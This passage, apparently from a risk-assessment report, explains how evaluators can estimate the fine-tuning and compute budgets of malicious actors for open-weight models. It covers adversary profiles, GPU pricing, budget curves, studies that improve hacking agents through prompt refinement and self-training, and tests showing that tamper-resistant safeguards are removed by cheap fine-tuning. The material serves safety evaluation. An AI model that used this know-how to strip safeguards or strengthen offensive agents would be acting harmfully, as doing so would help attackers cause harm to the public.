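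But it would be just as wrong to use Aum's $69 million as a fine-tuning budget. The cult spent that money on the whole effort to make the weapon, and a fine-tuned model could replace only part of that effort, mainly expert advice and troubleshooting. An attacker with the same total today would still need premises, equipment and materials. The sum also shows only that one group was willing to pay for chemistry. Assessors must judge for themselves whether such a group would risk a large share of its money on training a model, with no assurance that the training would work.

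Financing has also changed since Oftedal's data end. *Funding in Place* (Bauer and Levitt, 2022) describes a trend toward lone actors and small cells that fund themselves, which would make the typical attacker poorer. But it also finds that terrorist organizations have exploited local people and resources in weakly governed territory, which gives some organizations more to spend. Even in the earlier period, according to FFI, only one in four European cells received money from an international terrorist organization, so the cost of a cell's plot is a poor guide to how much money the organization whose cause it shares has.

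The records are therefore better evidence of how much money a type of group can raise than of how much it would pay for a better model. They make it reasonable to assume a budget of a few thousand dollars for a lone attacker and up to about $1 million for an established organization with a plan it considers important. There are precedents for larger budgets, but they don't form a pattern an assessor could generalize from.

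### A skilled individual with little money

Zhang uses two profiles to show how much the adjectives in company policies leave out. One is a radicalized graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone for several months, with access to a university laboratory and less than $1,000 (S2, P3, C1, I2, F1, T4). The other is a group of five criminals with $50,000 to $1 million, fair technical skill, limited knowledge of the target and no more than a week (S3, P2, C2, I3, F3, T2). Someone could call both "moderately capable", even though the researcher has more knowledge and time and far less money.

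Neither can fine-tune a model, because that requires S4 on Zhang's scale and both are below it. The researcher may belong at S1 rather than the profile's S2, since Zhang describes someone with little experience beyond consumer AI products. To see what the other attributes imply for a budget, suppose that the researcher has learned to fine-tune and is now at S4, with everything else the same.

At 20 hours a week for four months, the researcher can do about 350 hours of knowledgeable work. The medium budget in the earlier example includes 300 expert hours, which the assessor priced at $30,000 and the researcher supplies for free. It also includes 2,000 GPU hours at a total of $4,000, and the researcher can afford less than a quarter of them. An assessor who looked only at the researcher's $1,000 would choose something below the small budget, which assumes 20 hours of expert work. A realistic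 budget would combine roughly the expert labour of the medium budget with a small fraction of its computing. None of the three scores in the example applies to that combination, so the assessor would have to train the model a fourth time.

A P3 adversary has some expertise but cannot yet troubleshoot independently, so this person would accomplish less in 350 hours than a specialist would and will unknowingly include some incorrect training examples. The shortage of money, however, is the easiest constraint to remove, because a part-time job or a credit card could provide another $3,000. An assessor should probably rate this person F1 to F2 and test at the upper end.

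The criminals could afford the 60,000 GPU hours of the large budget, about $120,000, but they would have only a week to use them and nobody who could write good training examples. For hacking tasks, reinforcement learning could make up for some of the missing examples, though a week leaves little time to correct a run that goes wrong.

### When one group trains the model and another uses it

Both schemes describe a single adversary who fine-tunes the model and uses the result. With an open-weight model, these can be different people. A capable group can fine-tune the model and publish the modified weights, which novices can then download without paying anything toward the training.

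This means an assessor may need to assume more than a novice's budget even when the threshold is about novices. Such thresholds are common. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), developers' thresholds for cyberattacks mostly concern help to low-skilled attackers and generally leave out highly skilled, well-resourced ones. In the earlier example, an assessor who assumed a novice's small budget would pass the model, because its score of 44% is below the threshold of 60%. But if an organized group spent $420,000 fine-tuning the same model and published it, a novice could download a version that scores 64%.

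C(b) is the model's capability after fine-tuning with budget b. If a novice can spend n, and the largest budget used for any published version is p, the novice has access to at least the higher of C(n) and C(p). When p is larger than n and more fine-tuning increases capability, the novice's own budget makes no difference.

The assessor therefore needs one profile of the group that trains the model, to set the fine-tuning budget, and another of the user, to decide who takes part in the test. In an uplift trial, for example, the novices should receive the model that the assessor fine-tuned at the organized group's budget. Some evidence suggests that novices can benefit from a strong model. Zhang reports a March 2026 trial in which novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks as novices with ordinary internet search. The tasks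 tested knowledge, so the result doesn't show that the same people could do the laboratory work.

An organized group's budget applies to novices only under several conditions, one of which is that the model's weights have been released or leaked. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Once weights are out, nobody can reliably stop a modified version from spreading. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy agency, cites the French company Mistral, which released a model through a file-sharing network built to prevent any one party from controlling it.

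Someone also has to be willing to publish the fine-tuned model. Groups that want strangers to attack on their behalf have an obvious motive. ICCT describes a practice of keeping attacks cheap so that every supporter can join in, which suggests that some groups would see the point of paying once to improve a model for all their supporters. Criminals might sell access to a modified model. A research team with no harmful intent could also publish a model that it had fine-tuned for legitimate biology or security work, with skills that also help an attacker.

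The chance that someone publishes a dangerous version of a model depends heavily on how many groups could pay to train one. Suppose 200 groups could each spend $400,000, and each has a 1% chance of training and publishing a dangerous version. If they act independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If only five actors could spend $50 million, with the same 1% chance each, it is about 5%. These figures are invented and the groups would not be independent, but the comparison shows why an assessor should take an organized group's budget seriously for a novice threshold and can be more hesitant about a state's.

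States also have reasons not to publish. A state that released a stolen closed model would reveal the theft and hand the capability to its rivals, including groups that might attack it. If it had trained the model on secret weapons data, the release would give away that data too. A state's fine-tuning budget is normally appropriate for a threshold about states, where the same organization trains and uses the model. For that threshold, the assessor also has to consider marginal risk, the risk that a model adds beyond what existing models and other means already allow. This may be small for a state that can train its own comparable model. The Forum's members similarly say that skilled hackers may benefit less from AI tools at first, but add that such actors could do the greatest harm.

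When customers fine-tune a closed model through the developer's service, the trainer and the user are usually the same. The customer can share the account or pass on answers but cannot publish the model, so the customer's own budget is the right one to assume.

A novice without a laboratory, materials or practical skill may also gain almost nothing when a published model's score on troubleshooting questions rises from 44% to 64%. Someone who has only used chatbots may be unable to run a large model, though another person could offer it through a website. An assessor who expects such barriers should check them in the uplift trial. They are a reason to expect less uplift from the strong model, but they don't justify testing a weaker one.

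Publishing a fine-tuned model also affects how many people benefit from it. The Frontier Model Forum leaves open how to compare uplift that helps a single actor carry out one large attack with uplift spread over many novices, whose combined attacks might overwhelm defenders. A group that uses its model privately raises only the first concern. If it publishes the model, the training cost stays the same while the number of users may grow into the thousands, so a budget that looks too large for one novice may be small per attacker.

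Adversaries can also trade or pool resources. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief who steals a training technique but lacks the computing, data or engineers to use it might sell it to someone who has them. Similarly, the microbiologist could combine expertise and four months of time with the criminals' money and GPU hours. Together they might come close to the medium budget or exceed it, although neither could reach it alone. They would have to find and trust each other, which is a serious obstacle for people planning a crime, but an assessor who tests only one profile at a time would never examine the partnership.

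## Turning a tier into examples, expert hours and GPU hours

A threat-actor tier describes a person or group, but a testing team needs quantities: how many examples to prepare, how many expert hours to pay for and how many GPU hours to use. A cost formula connects the two:

Total cost = (GPU price × GPU hours per run × number of runs) + (hourly wage × hours per example × number of examples) + staff

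The medium budget in the earlier example covered eight runs of 250 GPU hours each, which cost $4,000 at $2 an hour. It also covered 5,000 examples, which took 300 expert hours, or 3.6 minutes per example, and cost $30,000 at $100 an hour. The total was $34,000, excluding staff costs.

An assessor should start with the amount the adversary would spend on the model, which is less than its total funds. A group with $1 million that needs $600,000 for premises, equipment and materials has a fine-tuning budget of $400,000. The assessor then subtracts staff costs, splits the remainder between computing and data, and divides each share by its unit price. Finally, the assessor checks whether the adversary has the time and people to use what the money would buy.

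### What belongs in each term

The GPU hours for a run are the number of GPUs multiplied by the hours each one runs. In supervised fine-tuning, they grow roughly in proportion to the amount of text in the examples and the number of passes over them. In RL, the model must also generate its attempts, which can take far more GPU time. A thousand attempts at each of 2,000 tasks, at 30 GPU seconds per attempt, take about 16,700 GPU hours, not counting the parameter updates.

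The number of runs has to include failures, since some runs crash, use poor settings or make the model worse. If each run independently has a 20% chance of reaching the capability the adversary wants, the adversary needs 11 runs for a 90% chance of at least one success. An assessor who counts only the successful run assumes the adversary succeeds on the first try, and underestimates the GPU hours needed for that 90% chance by a factor of 11.

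Runs also differ in size, because a sensible team tries out settings on small ones. Twenty pilot runs of 10 GPU hours each and two full runs of 400 each take 1,000 GPU hours in total, two and a half times as many as the final run. Testing the model after each run adds to that total.

The number of failed runs testers have is an imperfect guide to how many an adversary would have. A developer's engineers know how they trained the original model, so they probably waste fewer runs than an outsider would. But once someone publishes settings that work well on an open-weight model, later adversaries can skip most of the search.

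Hours per example vary the most in the data term. An expert may need half an hour to several hours to write an answer from scratch, or a few minutes to check someone else's draft. For RL, the data term covers writing the tasks and the programs or marking guides that score the attempts.

Two engineers at $150,000 a year each would cost $225,000 over the nine months of the large budget, adding more than half to its $420,000 for experts and GPUs. An adversary who does the engineering personally pays nothing for it, but the assessor should still record the hours because they limit how much else that person can do.

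### Three budgets, split evenly

The upper ends of Zhang's three lowest financial bands are $1,000, $50,000 and $1 million. The table splits each sum equally between computing and data and assumes staff cost nothing. The GPU price of $4.50 an hour comes from Wei's estimate, in *The “Bubble” of Risk*, that eight hours on an H100, an Nvidia chip that many people rent for fine-tuning, cost about $36. The table also assumes that an expert-written example costs $50, for half an hour of work at $100 an hour.

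| | $1,000 | $50,000 | $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money for each half | $500 | $25,000 | $500,000 |
| GPU hours at $4.50 | 111 | 5,556 | 111,111 |
| Examples at $50 | 10 | 500 | 10,000 |

The even split is for convenience. It would be best if 10% more GPU hours always added as much capability as 10% more examples, but there is no reason to expect that in general. Each column has about 11 GPU hours per example, which is much more than is useful for supervised fine-tuning, even with many failed runs. An adversary using that method should spend less on computing and more on data.

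An adversary using RL should do the opposite, provided a program can score the attempts. This matters most in the first column, where ten examples would teach a model very little. A person with $1,000 would do better with a method that needs no written answers, such as the self-training in Wei's study, which fine-tunes a model on its own successful attempts. The same $1,000 therefore buys more improvement in hacking, where an attempt visibly succeeds or fails, than in biology, where a person has to judge the answer.

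### Prices in 2026

Chip rental prices vary widely. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 an index of completed H100 rentals from specialist cloud companies stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate across 34 providers was $3.53. These measures draw on different data, so the gap between them doesn't show what a buyer saves by negotiating. A July survey by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026), gives a much wider range for essentially the same chip, from $1.38 an hour at the cheapest marketplaces to $12.29 at the largest cloud companies.

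The advertised median is probably the best single figure for a small adversary, who would rent a few chips for a short time and has no bargaining power. An organized group might get closer to $2.74 an hour. Long contracts are cheaper. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports $2.35 an hour for a one-year H100 rental in March 2026, but someone planning a crime would have little use for a contract that long.

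An adversary could also buy GPUs. Zhang puts the price of an H100 at roughly $40,000, not counting electricity or the rest of the machine, which would pay for more than 15 months of continuous rental at $3.53 an hour. Buying makes financial sense only for an adversary who plans to use the GPU for longer than that, although some might pay extra to keep their work off a cloud company's computers.

The $50 for an expert-written example remains an assumption. H100 hours have published prices because they are close to a standard product, but examples vary in length and difficulty, and their price also depends on the field, the expert's seniority and whether the expert writes or only checks. Experts in the medium budget cost $6 per example because they spent 3.6 minutes on each. A senior specialist who charges $200 an hour and takes two hours per example would cost $400. With $25,000, the adversary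 could buy about 4,200 examples at the lower price and 62 at the higher one. This 67-fold difference is much larger than the ninefold range for GPU rental, so the assessor's time is better spent on estimating the expert price.

The best source for that price is the assessor's own dataset, because a team that pays experts to write test questions or training material can record how long each item took and what it cost. The adversary's price would still differ, since experts might demand more for helping with a crime, or refuse, while a committed member of the group might work for nothing.

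Here is the earlier table with the 2026 GPU prices, and with each price halved.

| | $1,000 | $50,000 | $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU hours at $3.53 | 142 | 7,082 | 141,643 |
| GPU hours at $2.74 | 182 | 9,124 | 182,482 |
| GPU hours at half of $3.53 | 283 | 14,164 | 283,286 |
| Examples at $50 | 10 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Examples at $25 | 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 |

If one price halves and the budget split stays the same, the adversary gets twice as much of that item and no more of the other. An adversary who wants to keep the two in proportion can spend some of the saving on the other item and buy a third more of both. Either change is small compared with moving up one financial band, which multiplies everything by 20 or 50.

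Price changes can still matter near a threshold. The earlier example used $2 per GPU hour, which was below both mid-October figures. At $3.53, the large budget rises from $420,000 to about $512,000. An adversary who had $420,000 and kept the same experts could afford only 34,000 of the 60,000 GPU hours, and might not reach the 64% score that put the model above its threshold.

### Limits that money does not remove

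The formula leaves out calendar time, so an assessor has to check it separately. Suppose the adversary trains in rounds, each with a two-day run followed by three working days to study the result and prepare the next attempt. Ten rounds take 50 working days. Doubling the number of chips might cut each run to one day and the total to 40. An adversary with one month, or about 21 working days, can complete four rounds at the original speed, and could complete at most seven even if the runs took no time. Renting more chips does let the adversary train several versions in each round, which helps with the search for settings.

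Expert labour has a similar limit. The $1 million budget includes 10,000 examples at half an hour each, or 5,000 expert hours, which is about six months of full-time work for five people. A criminal group may know only one suitable person, who could work about 1,000 hours in those six months and produce 2,000 examples for $100,000. The remaining $400,000 of the group's data money could buy another 113,000 GPU hours, but as with the 300 expert hours in the first example, more computing on the same few examples may not help.

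Even GPU hours can be hard to get. SemiAnalysis reported that on-demand capacity was sold out across all GPU types in early 2026, and that customers kept their chips despite higher prices. Using 141,643 GPU hours in three months would take about 65 chips running continuously, which is a modest order. Using them in one week, the longest that Zhang's criminal group would wait, would take more than 840. A group with no credit history or company behind it would probably struggle to rent that many at short notice.

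For each component, an assessor should therefore calculate what the money buys, what the time allows and how much work the available people can do, then use the smallest of the three. The $1 million group with one expert and three months has 500 expert hours and 1,000 examples, even if it could afford more. A test that used 10,000 examples would not represent that group.

### Matching the technique to the adversary's skill

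An adversary with enough money for a technique may not know how to use it. The AI Security Institute uses elicitation experiments to relate a model's capabilities to different malicious actors. These actors vary in their technical ability to apply a technique, their expertise in writing prompts and judging answers, and their access to computing for the more demanding methods. A team can test the same model several times, adding techniques as the assumed actor becomes more capable.

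The Institute's examples of techniques are prompts that encourage planning, tools such as a command line, choosing the best of several answers, software that guides the model through a task step by step, and groups of model instances that criticize each other's work. A user can do all of these without changing the model. The list omits fine-tuning, so an assessor would have to add it for an open-weight model.

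Zhang proposes a protocol for each tier of technical sophistication. At the fourth tier, the protocol could combine fine-tuning with systematic prompt optimization and supporting software. Zhang gives examples only for the first and fourth tiers, but the definitions of the other tiers suggest what their protocols could include.

| Technical tier | Techniques to test | Where the money goes |
|---|---|---|
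| S1, uses existing interfaces | Prompting | Subscriptions or usage fees |
| S2, runs its own copy of a model | Prompting and repeated attempts | GPU hours for running the model |
| S3, builds tools around models | All of the above, plus tools and step-by-step software | Running the model and engineering time |
| S4, changes a model's weights | All of the above, plus fine-tuning | Every term in the formula |
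| S5, extends what the field can do | All of the above, plus new methods | Every term, with research staff probably the largest |

This scheme uses fine-tuning in addition to the other techniques. A team that fine-tunes a model and then asks it only plain questions assumes an adversary who can adjust the model's weights but wouldn't think to give it a command line. The Institute says research has found that elicitation techniques can improve performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would, so leaving them out could lower measured capability by more than a generous fine-tuning budget raises it.

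The adversary's domain knowledge should also affect who writes the training examples. If testers hire leading virologists to imitate a group whose members know only the basic concepts, the simulated adversary will have expertise the real group lacks. They could instead hire people with roughly the group's education, or restrict the experts to material such a group could find. For the test itself, Zhang suggests giving the model hints on the steps the adversary could do alone, so that the score reflects the steps where the adversary needs help.

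Zhang wants developers to register the protocol and the adversary's profile before testing, but a fixed protocol can become outdated. Wei describes five ways adversaries can improve a hacking agent autonomously, including self-training, so a third-tier adversary may soon be capable of what Zhang reserves for the fourth tier. If a technique is close to becoming easy, it seems safer to test it at the lower tier as well, particularly for open-weight models.

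### Training the model or running it for longer

An adversary can also spend GPU hours giving the existing model more steps per attempt or more attempts. Zhang reports that the UK institute studied this in 2026 on cyber tasks and found that success rates rose with the token budget, the amount of text the model may read and write while it works. Zhang concludes that earlier evaluations, which used very small token budgets, systematically underestimated what adversaries could do with a model's help.

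The finding is a reason to give the model a realistic running budget, but it doesn't settle whether an adversary should train or simply keep trying. That depends on how many tasks the adversary has. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, the number needed for an overall chance q of success is

k = ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − p)

Suppose a model breaks into a certain kind of system on 1% of attempts, and fine-tuning at the medium budget of $34,000 would raise this to 5%. For a 90% chance of success on one target, the adversary needs 230 attempts with the original model and 45 with the fine-tuned one. If each attempt uses a million output tokens, it costs $3 at the price Zhang gives for the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 in April 2026. The original model then costs $690 per target and the fine-tuned one $135, so training pays for itself only after about 61 targets. It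 would save money for a ransomware gang with hundreds of targets, but not for a group with only one.

Training pays for itself sooner when somebody has to check the results. If an expert needs 15 minutes at $100 an hour to tell whether an answer is right, each attempt costs $28 instead of $3, and training pays for itself by the seventh problem. Biology is probably closer to this case, because the adversary can't learn cheaply whether a suggested procedure would work. Repeated attempts are also less useful against a real network than in a practice environment that the tester can reset, because a failed intrusion may alert the defenders.

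Repeated attempts don't help if the model never produces the right answer. The formula gives an infinite number of attempts when p is zero, and in practice attempts aren't independent, because a model that misunderstands a problem tends to misunderstand it every time. Only training or a better prompt can then help. Prompts deserve attention because improving them takes few resources. Wei gave each method the same eight GPU hours and found the highest risk from repeatedly refining the prompt, ahead of self-training.

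An adversary can make thousands of attempts in parallel but has to do successive training runs one after another, so a group with only a week would probably use most of its computing for attempts rather than training.

Fine-tuning is more worthwhile when the model is shared. If a group publishes a model that cost $34,000 to fine-tune and 1,000 people use it, the training costs $34 per user, and each user saves $555 on every target. A novice with $200 couldn't afford the 230 attempts needed with the original model, but could afford the 45 needed with the published one.

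Nobody knows in advance the best way to divide the computing budget between fine-tuning and attempts, so an assessor can try several. Of the $50,000 budget, $25,000 is for computing. One test could spend all of that on attempts with the original model, about 8,300 at $3 each. Another could spend half on fine-tuning and half on attempts with the fine-tuned model. The assessor should report the higher score, since a competent adversary would also look for the better option. This costs more than a single test, but much of the work, such as the tasks and the scoring, is the same for both.

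### How often to refresh the prices

GPU rental prices moved quickly during 2026. An H100 cost $3.28 an hour on 7 September, up from $2.69 a month before, according to a Korean news report (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*). The cloud company Nebius raised its H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October (Asianet Newsable, *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*), its second increase in three months (Gopal and Jayaprakash, *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars*). But late in the year, SpaceX reportedly cut its rates for smaller clusters of newer Nvidia chips by 20% to 35% (Sen, *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*).

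A price that is six months old could therefore be wrong by a third or more. It seems reasonable for the team to look up prices when it fixes the budget for each assessment, and again before the verdict if more than three months have passed. A monthly average would be better than the rate on one day. Finding prices should be getting easier, because S&P Global Energy has announced daily US price assessments for four Nvidia chips, both per GPU hour, which suits the training part of the budget, and per million output tokens, which suits the running part.

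The assessor should record the chip along with the date and the price. At Nebius's October rates, a newer B200 chip costs $8.50 an hour, so it is cheaper only for work it does at least 1.9 times as fast as an H100. An adversary would choose whichever chip costs less for the job, and if a budget in "GPU hours" doesn't name the chip, the amount of work it represents could vary by a factor of two.

For an open-weight model, the assessor also has to consider prices after release. Rental prices normally fall as chips age, but Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that H100 rental prices had risen 35% since January 2026. Shortages end, though, and an assessor who used October's price for the whole life of the model would be assuming that chips stay scarce. The row with the halved GPU price is a more cautious basis for the years after release. For a $1 million adversary,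 it means testing at about 283,000 GPU hours.

Expert prices need a different kind of update, because wages change slowly but the hours per example can drop as soon as a better model can draft answers that an expert only has to check. If drafting by a new model cut the time from half an hour to ten minutes, the $50,000 budget would buy 1,500 examples instead of 500 at the same wage. At the start of each assessment, the assessor should time a small batch of examples using the best drafting tools available to the adversary, because an old figure would underestimate how many examples the adversary can buy.

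## Measuring how capability rises with the budget

A single fine-tuning run at the adversary's estimated budget is weak evidence of whether the model can reach the threshold. In the earlier example, the medium budget of $34,000 produced a score of 53% against a threshold of 60%. That score doesn't show whether doubling the budget would add one point or seven. Because the budget is a rough estimate, the assessor needs to know whether the verdict would change if the adversary had twice or ten times as much. A low score may also mean that the model lacks the capability, that the training run went badly, or that the test contains unusually hard questions.

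A budget curve plots measured capability against the fine-tuning budget. An assessor can find the budget on the curve at which the model crosses the threshold and compare it with what the adversary could spend. Microsoft also needs such a curve to keep its promise to extrapolate to the adversary's resources.

### How to measure a budget curve

The budget levels should be a constant multiple apart, such as $2,000, $8,000 and $32,000, because estimates of an adversary's budget are usually uncertain by a factor rather than by a fixed sum. If each level is four times the one below, testing all of them costs at most a third more than testing the highest alone (1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3). The team can also save on data by using part of the largest dataset for the smaller budgets.

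The assessor has to decide which components grow from level to level. A curve in which only GPU hours increase, with the same 500 examples throughout, describes an adversary who can't find more experts. It will probably flatten earlier than a curve in which examples and GPU hours grow together.

The team then trains the model at each level, searching for good settings each time, because settings that suit 500 examples may not suit 40,000. The budget should include this search. The team should also repeat the training, since changing only the random order of the examples produces a different model. Suppose three runs at one level score 58%, 62% and 66%. Their mean is 62%, with a standard error of about 2.3 points, but a team that did only one run might have landed on either side of a 60% threshold.

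An adversary who could compare the three models would keep the best one, so the assessor should too, but must not choose it by its score on the final test. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of a model that would all answer 53% of such questions correctly in the long run, and tests each on 100 questions. If their errors are independent, the best version will score about 62% by luck, which is above the threshold. To avoid this, the team should divide the tasks into three groups. It trains the model on the first, uses the second (the development tasks) to choose settings and runs, and leaves the third unused until the final test.

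The number of test questions limits the precision of each score. For a true score p and n independent questions, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 60% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 4.9 points, so a 95% confidence interval extends nearly 10 points either way. With 1,000 questions, it extends about 3 points.

Finally, the assessor finds the two neighbouring levels on either side of the threshold. If the lower budget b₁ gives a score s₁ and the higher budget b₂ gives s₂, the budget b at which the model reaches the threshold T is approximately

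log b = log b₁ + (log b₂ − log b₁) × (T − s₁)/(s₂ − s₁)

This draws a straight line between the points on a logarithmic budget scale, which fits levels that are a constant multiple apart.

### Misreading an invented curve

The table extends the earlier example with two more budget levels. All the numbers are invented.

| Budget | Careful measurement | Poorly tuned settings | Test questions leaked into training |
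|---|---|---|---|
| $2,100 | 44% | 44% | 45% |
| $8,500 | 47% | 46% | 49% |
| $34,000 | 53% | 50% | 58% |
| $120,000 | 62% | 54% | 70% |
| $420,000 | 64% | 55% | 75% |
| Budget at which the model reaches 60% | about $91,000 | not reached | about $42,000 |

A team that tests too few budget levels would get the crossing point wrong. With only the three original levels, the formula gives about $170,000, nearly twice the careful figure, because most of the rise happens between $34,000 and $120,000, where the team took no measurements. A team that stopped at $34,000 and extended the line from its two lowest original levels would get about $300,000. Either team would wrongly conclude that an adversary with $100,000 couldn't get the model past the threshold.

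In the column for poor tuning, the team found good settings at $2,100 and used them at every level. The scores barely rise after $120,000, so the model appears to have reached its limit, but the settings are limiting the score. The team can't tell these two explanations apart from the curve alone. It would have to try several new settings at the highest level and see whether the score changes. It should also try another kind of elicitation, since in *The Elicitation Game* some methods failed to recover any of a skill that fine-tuning brought out.

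Leaked questions raise the score instead. If a fraction f of the test questions also appears in the training data and the model answers all of those correctly, a true score s becomes f + (1 − f)s. In the table, f rises from 1% at the smallest budget to 30% at the largest, because a larger dataset is more likely to contain test questions. The leak makes an adversary with $50,000 look capable of something that would take $91,000. Overestimating capability is safer for the public than underestimating it, but it could lead a developer to withhold a useful model unnecessarily.

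Chance can also shift the whole curve. All five levels use the same test questions, so if those questions happen to be unusually easy or hard for the model, every score moves in the same direction. With 100 questions, a shift of 10 points is within the 95% interval. If the true scores were 10 points higher than in the careful column, the model would reach the threshold at about $17,000, and if they were 10 points lower, it would fall short even at $420,000. With 1,000 questions and a shift of 3 points either way, it would reach the threshold at between $60,000 and $225,000.

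Adding more questions doesn't help if the questions are poor. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) examined WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice biology questions that stands in for weapons-related knowledge. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. One model's score fell from 53% to 43% after the paper excluded questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. That 10-point drop is nearly as large as the 11 points that the invented model gained between budgets of $34,000 and $420,000.

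Fine-tuning may also teach a model the format of the test rather than the subject. To check for this, the same researchers trained two models on about 99,000 multiple-choice questions, after removing material related to their biology topics. Both models gained about two points on the biology test. An assessor could run a similar control at each budget level and attribute the control's gain to practice with the format.

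### Eight GPU hours on hacking tasks

Researchers at Princeton and two other institutions published curves of this sort for hacking in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025). Wei's blog post, the source of the $36 price for eight GPU hours, summarizes the paper. The paper assumes an adversary who has an agent, meaning a language model plus software that lets it run commands, and can change both parts. The adversary has a fixed amount of computing and no outside help, meaning no expert, extra training data or stronger model. The researchers excluded outside help because it would obscure how much of the danger came from the model itself. The adversary improves the agent using only information on which attempts succeeded.

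They also distinguished targets that an attacker can reset or copy from targets that keep a record of earlier attempts. An attacker can retry the first kind, such as a program on the attacker's own machine, as often as the budget allows. For the second kind, such as a login page that locks an account after several failures, the researchers assumed a single attempt.

The model was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model for programming. The main benchmark, InterCode CTF, has 100 tasks from a high school hacking competition. In each task, the agent has to find a hidden piece of text. The researchers removed ten tasks that no longer worked or needed image recognition, then split the other 90 into 54 development tasks and 36 test tasks of similar difficulty. The unimproved agent solved a test task 58% of the time on a single attempt.

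They compared five kinds of improvement under a budget of eight H100 GPU hours.

| Improvement | What the adversary does | What it cost, or what eight GPU hours allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Runs the agent on the same task again | Up to 33 attempts |
| More rounds | Lets the agent take more steps per attempt | Gains on a single attempt stopped at 40 rounds, after 2.5 GPU hours |
| Prompt refinement | Has the model revise its instructions after each failure | Up to 15 revisions |
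| Self-training | Fine-tunes the model on its own successful attempts | 7.1 GPU hours, including the test |
| Workflow refinement | Has the model redesign the software around it | About 2 GPU hours per redesign, plus 1.3 for the test |

Prompt refinement on targets the attacker could retry gave the best result within the budget. It was more than 40% above the baseline, which implies that the agent solved at least 81% of the tasks. The researchers plotted each method's performance against GPU hours, so readers can also see which method did best at budgets below eight hours.

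The 40% gain is not an effect of fine-tuning, because prompt refinement leaves the model's weights unchanged. Most of the gain came from trying again. After ten rounds of prompt refinement, an average of 6.7 of the 36 test tasks remained unsolved, compared with 7.0 after ten plain repetitions. This difference is too small to establish which method is better, though both clearly beat a single attempt.

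Only self-training involved fine-tuning, and the evidence on it is mixed. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 33 successful attempts at the development tasks. They report that a model trained for five passes over this data consistently beat the original on the test tasks. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's count of failures, in which the original failed 16.2 of the 36 test tasks on average, against 16.8 after five passes and 16.6 after ten. With ten passes, the model did better on a single attempt at the development tasks, but its answers became less varied, so it gained less from repeated tries. An assessor who looked only at single attempts at the development tasks would have picked the wrong model.

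The 7.1 GPU hours for self-training cover collecting the successful attempts, one five-pass training run and the test. They don't include the ten-pass version the researchers also trained or their comparison of two ways of preparing the data.

The researchers attempted each task 12 times and estimated the uncertainty by resampling those attempts 5,000 times. They did not resample the tasks, so their intervals don't account for the chance that a different set of 36 tasks would have been easier or harder. This variation between tasks could add a standard error of up to about 8 percentage points at a score of 58%.

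They chose a very small budget to show that even minimal computing makes a difference. Their $36 is less than 4% of $1,000, the top of Zhang's lowest financial band. The curves are therefore good evidence that an assessment that doesn't allow for improvement understates what a low-budget adversary can do, but they don't show what $50,000 would add. The researchers suggest that assessors should at least keep increasing the attempts and rounds until the score stops rising, and show that it has stopped.

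### Safeguards tested against a stated attack

More measurements come from research on safeguards for open-weight models. Some developers try to make a model hard to fine-tune for harmful purposes by removing dangerous material from its original training data or by altering the finished model. Researchers test these safeguards by fine-tuning the model on material related to the forbidden subject and recording how much it learns. They usually measure the length of the attack in steps, where each step is one update of the model's parameters based on a batch of examples.

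To test filtering of training data, O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with documents related to biological threats removed. Before fine-tuning, the unfiltered model scored about 44% on the harder version of WMDP-Bio, and one of the filtered models scored 34%. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on biology text for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, in four separate runs. The filtered models still resisted this fine-tuning, while earlier safeguards that altered a finished model had generally failed within several hundred steps.

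The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or 34 GPU hours. At $3.53 an hour, the H100 price used earlier, that is about $120, though an H200 costs somewhat more. Even if each of the four runs took that long, the computing would have cost only hundreds of dollars. The result also applies only to a model that answers from memory. The filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, and no safeguard in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with such information. An adversary who can search the scientific literature might therefore need a much smaller fine-tuning budget than this test suggests.

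*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), by Tamirisa and colleagues, introduced TAR, a method that trains a finished model against simulated attacks. They described it as the first method to be robust under the rigorous tests they considered. Later testers judged it less favorably. In *TamperTest*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) fine-tuned eleven models for 500 steps each and tested them every 100 steps, because a safeguard that fails at step 50 is much weaker than one that fails at step 400, even if both models end up with the same score. At each test they multiplied the model's error rate on dangerous biology questions by its accuracy on general questions, then averaged the product over the attack. A high average means the model kept answering the dangerous questions badly and the general ones well.

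The TAR model came last, with 0.145 in the paper's table and 0.161 in its text. Its average error rate on the dangerous questions was 92%, higher than the 75% expected from random guessing on four-choice questions. The model was probably no longer giving usable answers, and its general accuracy was only 14%. A safeguard can appear to hold because fine-tuning is damaging the whole model. An adversary would discard such a model and try gentler settings, so an assessor should plot general ability alongside the dangerous capability.

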